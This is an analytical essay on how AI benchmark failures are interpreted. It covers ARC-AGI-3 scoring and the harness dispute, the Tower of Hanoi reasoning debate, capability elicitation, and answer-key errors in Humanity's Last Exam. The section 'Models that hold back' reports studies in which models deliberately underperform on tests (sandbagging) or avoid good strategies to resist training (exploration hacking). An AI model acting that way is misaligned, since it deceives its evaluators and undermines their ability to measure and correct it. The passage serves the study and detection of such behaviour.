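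Finally, about ten members of the public try each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They have not seen the games before, and they receive $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solve. The technical paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. The studio considers a game for the benchmark only if at least two people independently finish every level, and sends the others back to their developers.

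ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the result as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. The 100% means that every game was solved by at least one person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. A model's failure on r11l is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that AI can do whatever an ordinary person can, but failure on bp35 is a doubtful one.

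### The human baseline and the efficiency score

The foundation scores each level by comparing the number of actions a system takes, a, with a human baseline, h:

> level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finishes four of the five levels gets at most 66.7%.

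Testers stop a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least 4%. Using too many actions therefore cannot alone explain the scores below 1% in March 2026. The models left nearly all the heavily weighted levels unfinished.

On April 14, 2026, shortly after launch, the foundation changed the baseline for each level from the second-best human player to the median among those who completed the level, because one person's lucky early choice could set the standard. It also raised the ceiling for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer keep a strong player below 100% overall. The technical paper's text gives the ceiling as 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15, which allows 132%. Scores rose by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

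The revision made the test slightly easier, so it doesn't support the suspicion that the foundation changed the threshold to keep AI below it. But a perfect score now means playing like a typical person among those who finished, rather than like one of the best people tested. The median leaves out people who gave up, and the baseline for the last level of bp35 comes from only two players.

The score counts only moves, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them, and its earlier training isn't counted. The foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won, but Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the baseline, on average. Its near-perfect run on 55 games cost about $19,000, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus for solving it.

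An AI that matches people in number of moves does not necessarily match them in learning efficiency as Chollet defines it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* recommended against using such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes, and a large language model has been trained on far more text than anyone could read. This doesn't matter under Kamradt's observational definition, which depends only on whether the model can do the task.

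### How long each generation lasted

ARC Prize's *Results* lists dated scores for current models. The table combines some of these scores with the contest results and launch score from the technical paper. A dash means these sources give no score.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | – | – |
| 2024 | Best contest result | 53.5% | – | – |
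| 2025 | Contest winner | – | 24% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2, 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI for about five years, until reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to make progress on it in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2 remained hard for about one year. The Decoder described both sets as effectively saturated when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to saturation in just over five months, but only in a test setting that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. In the foundation's standard setting, Astra scored 62.7%.

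Systems that run on a small budget took longer. The foundation's contests require programs to work offline and winners to publish their code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the results announced on December 4 scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24% a year before, and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Whether a task is still hard for AI depends partly on how much computation the AI may use.

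### Practising the format

Chollet had tried to make practice useless by giving each puzzle its own rule, keeping the final test puzzles private, and choosing tasks for which he thought new examples would be hard to generate automatically.

Language models have made it possible to train for ARC puzzles that are kept private. The technical paper describes how a developer could do this. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC format and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this often enough yields millions of puzzles, which densely sample everything the format allows. A private puzzle will then resemble one the model has already practised, so the model has little left to learn during the test. A held-out set does not prevent this contamination by close relatives of the test items if the hidden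 puzzles are of the same kind as the public ones.

The foundation believes this happened with both sets of grid puzzles, whether or not the developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles represent colours by numbers, but the foundation's prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or include the colour code. The model's reasoning still correctly matched colours to numbers, as in "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)."

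The model had almost certainly seen ARC data in training. This is weaker evidence that practice explains the high scores, because the code is public and a model could have learned it from ordinary web pages. Practice was also not always enough to produce a high score. The team that won the 2025 contest trained a small model on synthetic puzzles and scored only 24%.

In the July 2026 row of the table, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both sets of grid puzzles but 7.78% on the games, which rely on the same core knowledge. If the puzzle scores had reflected a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules, the model should have done better on the games. Some of the drop must have other causes, since the games also require exploration, memory and planning. *PotARCin* (2026) investigates a similar doubt within ARC-AGI-1 by testing whether a model that draws the right grid has learned the rule well enough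 to reuse it in closely related applications.

The foundation concluded that private tasks must differ in kind from public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. Outsiders therefore cannot examine most of the games used to support the claims about AI. The human recordings that the foundation released also cover only the 25 public games.

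### Who chooses the tasks

A single organisation writes the games, recruits the players, sets the baseline and keeps the official scores. This matters less for refuting a universal claim, because a valid failure counts no matter who finds it. Chollet conceded in 2019 that preferring one scope of tasks to another is "entirely subjective," and argued that human tasks are the only scope that people can meaningfully assess. Anyone can check whether people can play the public games by watching the 342 recorded attempts.

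The choice matters much more when someone treats the score as a measure of how far AI still has to go. ARC Prize encourages this reading in its *ARC-AGI Series*, which calls ARC-AGI "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence." But the gap shrank from 99 points to almost nothing in five months, so it was probably never a good measure of how far AI lagged behind people in general.

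*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The foundation largely agrees. Kamradt told Scientific American that the original test does not measure AGI because its domain is limited. After Astra's result, ARC Prize wrote that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format," fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

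That answer is sound, but it means that passing narrow puzzles shows ability only on puzzles of that kind, even though failing them is enough to refute a claim about "any skill." In 2019 Chollet was more hopeful, and suggested that a program able to solve ARC at human level would have a range of uses close to that of human cognition. He called this "highly speculative," and compared it with the hope in the 1970s that progress in computer chess would lead to broad abilities. He also listed as a weakness that nobody had tested whether ARC scores predict performance on anything else.

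### A test that changes after every success

The technical paper calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the test as AI improves. A developer could fairly complain that a system can pass each version but never complete the series. ARC Prize replies that the series will end when its designers can no longer find tasks that people can do and AI cannot. It also says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI." This is consistent with its confidence, while scores were low, that AGI had not arrived, because failures can refute a claim of universal capability even though successes cannot prove it.

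The complaint still has some force, because the foundation has not said how long its designers must search without success before they concede. If such tasks were running out, new ones would become harder to find. Chollet made the first thousand puzzles himself. The second set required more than 400 human testers. The third required a game studio, 414 candidate games and nearly 500 testers, and according to the technical paper, thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. Each generation also lasted less time than the one before. This suggests that such tasks are becoming scarce, though three generations are a small sample, and the designers changed what they were testing between the second and the third.

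The next version may make it harder to follow the series' founding rule that tasks should be easy for people. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones. Few people produce a new idea on demand in a 90-minute session. The designers will have to either find tasks that require only small inventions ordinary people can reliably make, or compare AI with unusually inventive people, which would test a different claim.

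Kamradt's observational definition covers any problem that "humanity in general" can find, not only ARC tasks. In September 2026, people still read clock faces better than the best model, and under this definition that counts against a claim of AGI as much as an unsolved ARC game would.

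## The 2026 dispute over test settings: when a failure is not the model's

A failed task counts against an AI model only if the test conditions were fair. In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games of ARC-AGI-3. Its failures looked like counterexamples to any claim that it learns as well as people do. On July 29 OpenAI traced much of the failure to the harness, the software around the model.

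The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately kept its harness minimal. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an early experiment in which researchers built more elaborate harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of the game tr87, one of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the same model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that specially built harnesses do not generalise and that its message format was not what held the models back. The second conclusion was premature, because a good strategy can make up for a bad format. Success with a hand-made strategy therefore does not show that the format has no effect on scores.

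### What the model lost between moves

A language model has access to material from earlier requests only if the software around it, called the harness, sends that material again. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness sends the model a grid, the model produces private reasoning and then replies with a move, and the harness plays the move and sends the next grid. The foundation's instructions to the model included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," but the private reasoning was not part of the reply.

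OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol therefore had access to its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but to none of the thinking behind them. For example, Sol might work out on move 12 that one key turns a bucket, and that the bucket must face the canvas before it pours. If its reply contained only the name of the key, then on move 13 Sol would have a record of pressing the key but would have to work out the reason again.

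The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 grids. The sixth level of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a player would no longer be able to see its first moves by the time it finished that level.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that gets too long, so that the model keeps the gist of the early moves. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. This score was still below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, so the settings explain only part of the failure.

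Before OpenAI's rerun, people had reasonably read the low scores as faults in reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two earlier models. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 tended to name the right idea and then drop it for another, such as a comparison with Tetris or Pong. In the game that OpenAI later chose for its demonstration, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with the two settings. Sol is a stronger model than GPT-5.5, so its result does not disprove the earlier diagnosis. But if the harness erases a model's thoughts after every move, one would also expect the model to keep reopening settled questions.

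The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had come close to the explanation by suggesting that the low scores might be a "fleeting artifact" that would disappear once models had better memory. Sol already had some of that memory, but the harness was discarding it.

### Two ideas of a fair test

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He saw a "potential parity issue" in testing companies' models with different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

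The foundation nevertheless kept its minimal harness, now called the standard harness, for good reasons. Using one interface for all models makes their scores comparable. The harness also supplies everything needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under these conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. A person told that they would remember only their own notes would start taking careful ones. The foundation also has reason to distrust clever harnesses. To show how much a harness can raise scores, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from people.

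OpenAI's argument is based on how its models are trained and used. A model's private reasoning stays in the conversation during training, as it does in ChatGPT and the company's programming tool, Codex. This training does little to teach a model to repeat its reasoning in its replies. A test that removes the reasoning measures the model in a set-up that few of OpenAI's users encounter. OpenAI added that it had seen the same thing on other public benchmarks.

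The foundation's argument is weakest where it compares models with people. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give people and AI "the exact same testing procedure." Its human players had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. To match the standard harness, the human baseline would have to come from people who could carry only written notes from one move to the next.

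OpenAI's argument has gaps too. If each company chooses the settings that suit its model, a difference between two scores may reflect the companies' software as much as their models. And "real-world use" means use in OpenAI's own products, so the results are of limited use to developers who build on the model in other ways.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the conditions are part of the claim being tested. A failure under the standard harness is not a counterexample to the claim that Sol can learn an unfamiliar game when it has the memory its makers designed for it, but it is a counterexample to the claim that Sol can cope with any workable interface. A claim of general intelligence arguably includes the second claim, so the foundation's position has some merit.

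### Astra's scores under both harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the 55 semi-private games under both sets of conditions. The "provider adapter" in the table keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. Each row is a level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
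| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the adapter, scores at different effort settings stay within about three percentage points of each other, and these differences may be chance because the foundation normally runs each setting once. Under the standard harness, scores range over 45 points. The adapter adds 80 points at low effort but only 36 at maximum effort, so higher effort makes up for some of the lost memory, at least once effort is above "low."

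Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, and the foundation does not explain why. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness preserves, whereas at low effort it thinks in private and loses the result. If so, the 17.5% score depended more on where Astra's reasoning was stored than on its quality.

The adapter was also cheaper in every row, so the higher score didn't come from a bigger budget. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and took less than a third of the time.

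### Comparisons that crossed harnesses

OpenAI's launch post listed Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, and disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run with a different harness. Many readers never saw the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness, and this is the score to compare with Sol's 7.8%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, led with the standard score and also reported the 99.9%.

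Comparing Sol under the standard harness with Astra on the adapter misleadingly suggests that the new model is 92 points better. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol when both used the standard harness, and the adapter added the other 37. This breakdown is incomplete because neither company has given a score for Sol with the adapter on the same private games. Sol gained 25 points from the two settings on the public games, so they would probably have raised its private score too and narrowed the 92-point gap.

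TNW's headline overcorrects, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and Sol scored only 38.3% on the public set with similar settings. Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but not every model would reach that score with it.

Some comparisons also used scores from different task sets. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. Readers can't easily correct for this difference, because the technical paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder.

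Choosing the best run causes a smaller distortion. OpenAI's table gives each model's highest score at any effort, and 99.9% was the best of six adapter results. According to TNW, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch had 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. The difference is small here, but the best of several single runs tends to overstate a typical run's score.

ARC Prize now reports both conditions, and the gap between them has persisted since Astra. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% under the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. In the foundation's results list, Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%, evidently with an adapter, so the choice of harness reverses the order of the two models. The list also puts Sol's 7.78% and Astra's 99.95% in one column, although they come from different harnesses, so the column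 shows a steeper rise than the models alone produced.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A year earlier, researchers had argued over the same problem with much simpler puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

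Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the models also produced less reasoning text, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not noticeably help. The paper presented this as evidence of a basic limit in how such models reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which originally named Anthropic's model Claude Opus as its first author. He objected that the models had to write out every move, and that some cut the list short with a note that it was getting too long. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, models wrote one that worked. He also noticed that the Apple team's test had marked models wrong on some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. These puzzles require pairs of people to cross in a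 small boat without certain people meeting unguarded, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

Lawsen later described his reply as a joke that had got out of hand, and it contained mistakes. It estimated that the text needed grows with the square of the number of moves, but the length of a plain list is proportional to the number of moves. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for ten disks needs about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000. For 13 disks, the list alone needs about 82,000. The limit therefore explains failures on the largest puzzles but not the failures that began at around eight or ten disks.

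Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both disputed tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, a model solved cases with more than 100 pairs. But when they let models work through the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to be enormous, the models still faltered at about eight disks.

The objections removed the unsolvable puzzles and the largest towers from the evidence, but a real weakness remained, including on a small river crossing. The Apple team had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the 31-move tower but not the crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

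A small, constant error rate could look like a collapse on a graph of finished puzzles, even if the model doesn't stop reasoning at some threshold. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes m moves with probability p^m. At 99.9% per move, it finishes five disks 97% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and 13 disks almost never. A constant error rate would not explain why the models did less reasoning as the puzzles grew, or why they failed on an 11-move crossing.

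In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used outside software to deal with such errors. With a small model, they solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their software gave the model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and sampled answers until one had a large enough lead over the others. This refutes the claim that no system built on such a model can carry out a long solution. It is weak evidence about whether the model alone could have planned the solution or kept track of it.

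### How hard did anyone try?

When a model fails, the tester learns that it fell short with the prompts, tools and training that the tester used. "The model cannot do this" is a much larger claim. In symbols, it reads

> ∀e ∈ E: r(S, t, e) < P(t),

where E is the set of all permitted ways of eliciting the ability and r is the result that system S gets on task t with method e. This is a universal claim too, and one success refutes it. A failure therefore shows a lack of ability only relative to the elicitation effort that someone has made.

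Sol's scores on the public games varied widely with the test setup, even though the model's weights stayed the same. OpenAI's two settings had nearly tripled its score. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 95.35% with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. They reran any game that scored below 80 at higher effort and kept the better score. Anyone building a harness could also study the public games, so knowledge of them may have raised the score. Even so, the result shows that 13.3% was not the most the model could do.

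Nobody knows the most an ordinary model can do, so it's impossible to tell how much ability an elicitation method has missed. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with what the model could do with it.

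A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the full ability. Training on one kind of task sometimes restored ability on others. When testers could grade answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, often worked. Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a problem if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people testing it.

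These locks may have been unusually easy to bypass. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) made one that was harder to bypass, using a training method that disrupts the model's internal representations when the password is missing. Better prompts still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only further training did. A tester who tried many prompts but no further training would have wrongly concluded that the model could not program at that level.

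### Models that hold back

Researchers planted the hidden abilities in these experiments. A model might also underperform to avoid the consequences it expects from a good score, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test along with a document saying that a score above 50% would lead developers to remove their arithmetic skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 99% when the document described a reward for high scores and 34% when it described a penalty. The researchers had built the situation to provoke sandbagging, so the result shows that a model can sandbag but not how often models do.

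Sandbagging undermines a counterexample search because a model that deliberately holds back can make its failures look consistent and believable, and repeating the test will only reinforce that impression. Other artefacts, such as a short memory or an unsolvable puzzle, by contrast, stay the same however the model responds.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested whether sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can be detected. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Examining a model's answers did not expose sandbagging when the model imitated a weaker one well. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement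 after training does not prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

Training can also fail to draw out a model's best strategy, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to avoid trying good strategies, and those models resisted attempts to draw out the ability by reinforcement learning. Demonstrations do not depend on what the model tries, which is a reason to use them where testers can produce them.

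### Separating a weakness from an artefact

No single check covers all of these cases, but a tester can rule out the main artefacts fairly cheaply before calling a failure a counterexample:

- Run a solver, or a person, through the same interface with the same limits. This would have exposed the impossible river crossings in minutes.
- Read the record of the run. A model that stops because its answer is getting long has a different problem from one that had room to continue and made an illegal move.
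- Change one setting at a time. OpenAI's gain combines retained reasoning with compaction, so it does not show how much each contributed.
- Find out where the failures begin. If they start well below the limit on text or memory, as they did on the Tower of Hanoi, the limit cannot be the whole cause.
- Try any improved harness on held-out tasks. The harness that lifted Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game did nothing for it on another.
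- Train the model on a few correct demonstrations, and give the same training to a comparison model known to lack the ability. If only the first improves sharply, it probably had the ability already. If both improve, the training may have taught it to them.

Outsiders often cannot train a model further, because companies rarely give them access to its weights. But outsiders can at least report which prompts, tools and settings they tried and how much they spent, so that the next tester knows where to start.

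## Humanity's Last Exam and machine-written tests: keeping the questions that models fail

Even under fair conditions, a model can be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Such false failures accumulate under adversarial filtering, in which testers keep only the questions that chosen models fail. The best-known test made this way is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025.

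Researchers used this method before Humanity's Last Exam. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Yixin Nie and colleagues had people write sentences to fool a model that judged whether one text implied another. They ran three rounds, each with a stronger model. In 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues presented Dynabench, a website that opened the same kind of contest to the public for several language tasks. By 2024 the leading models scored about 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam turned to specialists for harder questions.

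### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people contributed, competing for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors whose questions were accepted could also become co-authors of the paper. Every question needed a short answer that a computer could check. The University of Sydney's (2026) examples include translating ancient Palmyrene script and counting the paired tendons that one small bone supports in a hummingbird.

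Contributors submitted questions through a site that tested each one on several leading models. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, these were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no picture. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

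Reviewers with graduate training then commented on these questions and scored them, and the organisers and other experts made the final choice. The published exam contains about one question for every 28 attempts, and the organisers hold back a private set to detect models tuned to the public one. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The process therefore tested thoroughly whether questions were hard for models, but often only a question's author had confirmed that the answer was right.

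Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4% and other subjects 9%. This mix reflects who took part and which fields have short, checkable answers. Tung Nguyen of Texas A&M University wrote 73 of the public questions.

Texas A&M's *Don't Panic* gives the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam as 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1. By February 2026 the best models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 40% to 50%.

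### A second try at failed questions

The three models with those first scores had all been used to filter the questions, so they had already failed most of the questions they were scored on. Multiple-choice questions make up about 24% of the exam and have at least five options, so random guessing on them could earn up to 5% of the exam's marks. GPT-4o scored less than that on the whole exam, probably because the filter tended to keep questions with a tempting wrong option.

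Filtering also has a less obvious effect, because a model's answer to the same question can vary between attempts. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly 90% of the time and the other 300 correctly 10% of the time.

| Questions | Number | Chance of a right answer | Expected failures | Of these, right on a second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 700 | 90% | 70 | 63 |
| Harder | 300 | 10% | 270 | 27 |
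| All | 1,000 | 66% on average | 340 | 90 |

The model averages 66% on the full set. If testers keep only the questions it fails, an expected 340, and run it on them again, it scores 90 out of 340, or about 26%. This is far below its average because most of the easier questions have gone, but well above the zero it scored on them the first time because some of those failures were slips. A new version that was no better would therefore appear to have gained 26 points.

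In general, if the model gets question i right with probability p_i, its expected score on the questions it failed once is approximately

> Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / Σ (1 − p_i).

A stricter filter removes most of the slips. If a question is kept only when the model fails it on all four of four independent tries, almost none of the 700 easier questions remain, along with about 197 of the harder ones, and the model scores about 10% on its next try.

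Stricter filtering does not make comparisons between models fairer. A second model might also average 66% but have successes unrelated to the first model's. On the 340 questions that the first model failed, the second would score about 66% and the first 26%. The test would show a 40-point gap between two equally good models only because the first was used to filter the questions.

Jason Phang and colleagues found this problem in real tests in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered test sets with 18 models in turn. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models depended heavily on which model had done the filtering. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human labellers had disagreed.

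### How wrong keys collect

Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and the model is marked wrong on all 30 and gets 10% of the other 970 wrong. The filter then keeps 127 questions: the 30 with wrong keys and 97 with correct ones. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 3% in the original set to about 24% in the filtered set.

If w is the share of wrong keys among the submitted questions and f is the model's failure rate on the sound ones, then

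> share of wrong keys among the questions kept = w / (w + (1 − w)f).

The share of kept questions with wrong keys grows as models improve. If the filter model got 99% of the sound questions right, the share would be about 76%. This estimate is slightly too pessimistic because it assumes that a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key, and a model and an author can share a misconception.

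Repeating the test exposes slips but not a wrong answer key, because a model that gives the right answer will disagree with the wrong key every time. A model that consistently fails a question may therefore be answering it correctly. The remedy is for someone other than the question's author to solve it. In the example, reviewers who caught four out of five wrong keys would leave six among 103 questions, or about 6%. The exam's five-minute rule made this check unlikely for the most specialised questions, and its prizes rewarded a wrong key that reviewers missed as much as a difficult problem.

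### What the audits of the exam found

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for scientific research, published the best-known outside audit of the exam in July 2025. It found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, and it released a smaller set of vetted questions. FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models could not answer.

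One of its examples was a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key lists oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. Chemists expect that in bulk it would be a solid and more reactive than the other noble gases, so a model could reasonably answer "radon" instead.

Before release, the organisers ran their own audit by recruiting students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full. Auditors, authors and organisers discussed disputes until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised questions with similar faults and repeated the audit on 200 others. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a final expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, and a sample of 200 gives a margin of error of roughly five points either way. FutureHouse's criticism prompted a later review of biology,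 chemistry and health questions, which found a rate of about 18%.

That rate rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Most of the gap between the organisers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from the rule for settling disagreements. The organisers argued that a single reviewer often lacks the knowledge needed to see why an answer is right, such as a decades-old paper, and that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience. This is a fair reason not to assume that an answer is wrong because it conflicts with the literature, but a question is of little use as a counterexample if only its author can confirm the answer. The organisers also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they revise as people report errors.

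*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of the reasoning behind models' answers, reports a close physics review of 99 of the exam's questions. Sixteen had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible, a share close to the organisers' overall figure. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One question, about metal fatigue, depends on a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that picks it is marked wrong however good its reasoning is.

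The most extensive audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each problem, its answer and its written solution separately. Several leading models also attempted every question eight times, which showed where their answers disagreed most with the answer key. Experts at Alibaba, the Chinese company where the researchers work, made the final decisions. They approved 668 questions without changes. Where they thought a flawed question could be fixed, two teams independently proposed repairs, which produced 1,143 corrected questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

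The 46% includes questions with problems other than a wrong key, such as ambiguous wording, missing assumptions and faulty explanations. The uncertain group also contains questions from fields where the team saw no objective way to settle the answer. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. Part of that gain could be circular, because if reviewers look hardest at questions where models reject the key, they will tend to find the errors that hurt models and overlook the ones that help them. Human experts made the final decision on each repair, which limits this bias but does not remove it.

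Anyone who has several models' answers to a test can do a version of this check with little effort. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, sent a question for manual review if at most one of the tested models had answered it correctly. The review found two wrong answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. Errors like these are concentrated among the questions that models fail, which spoils a filtered test but helps an auditor find them.

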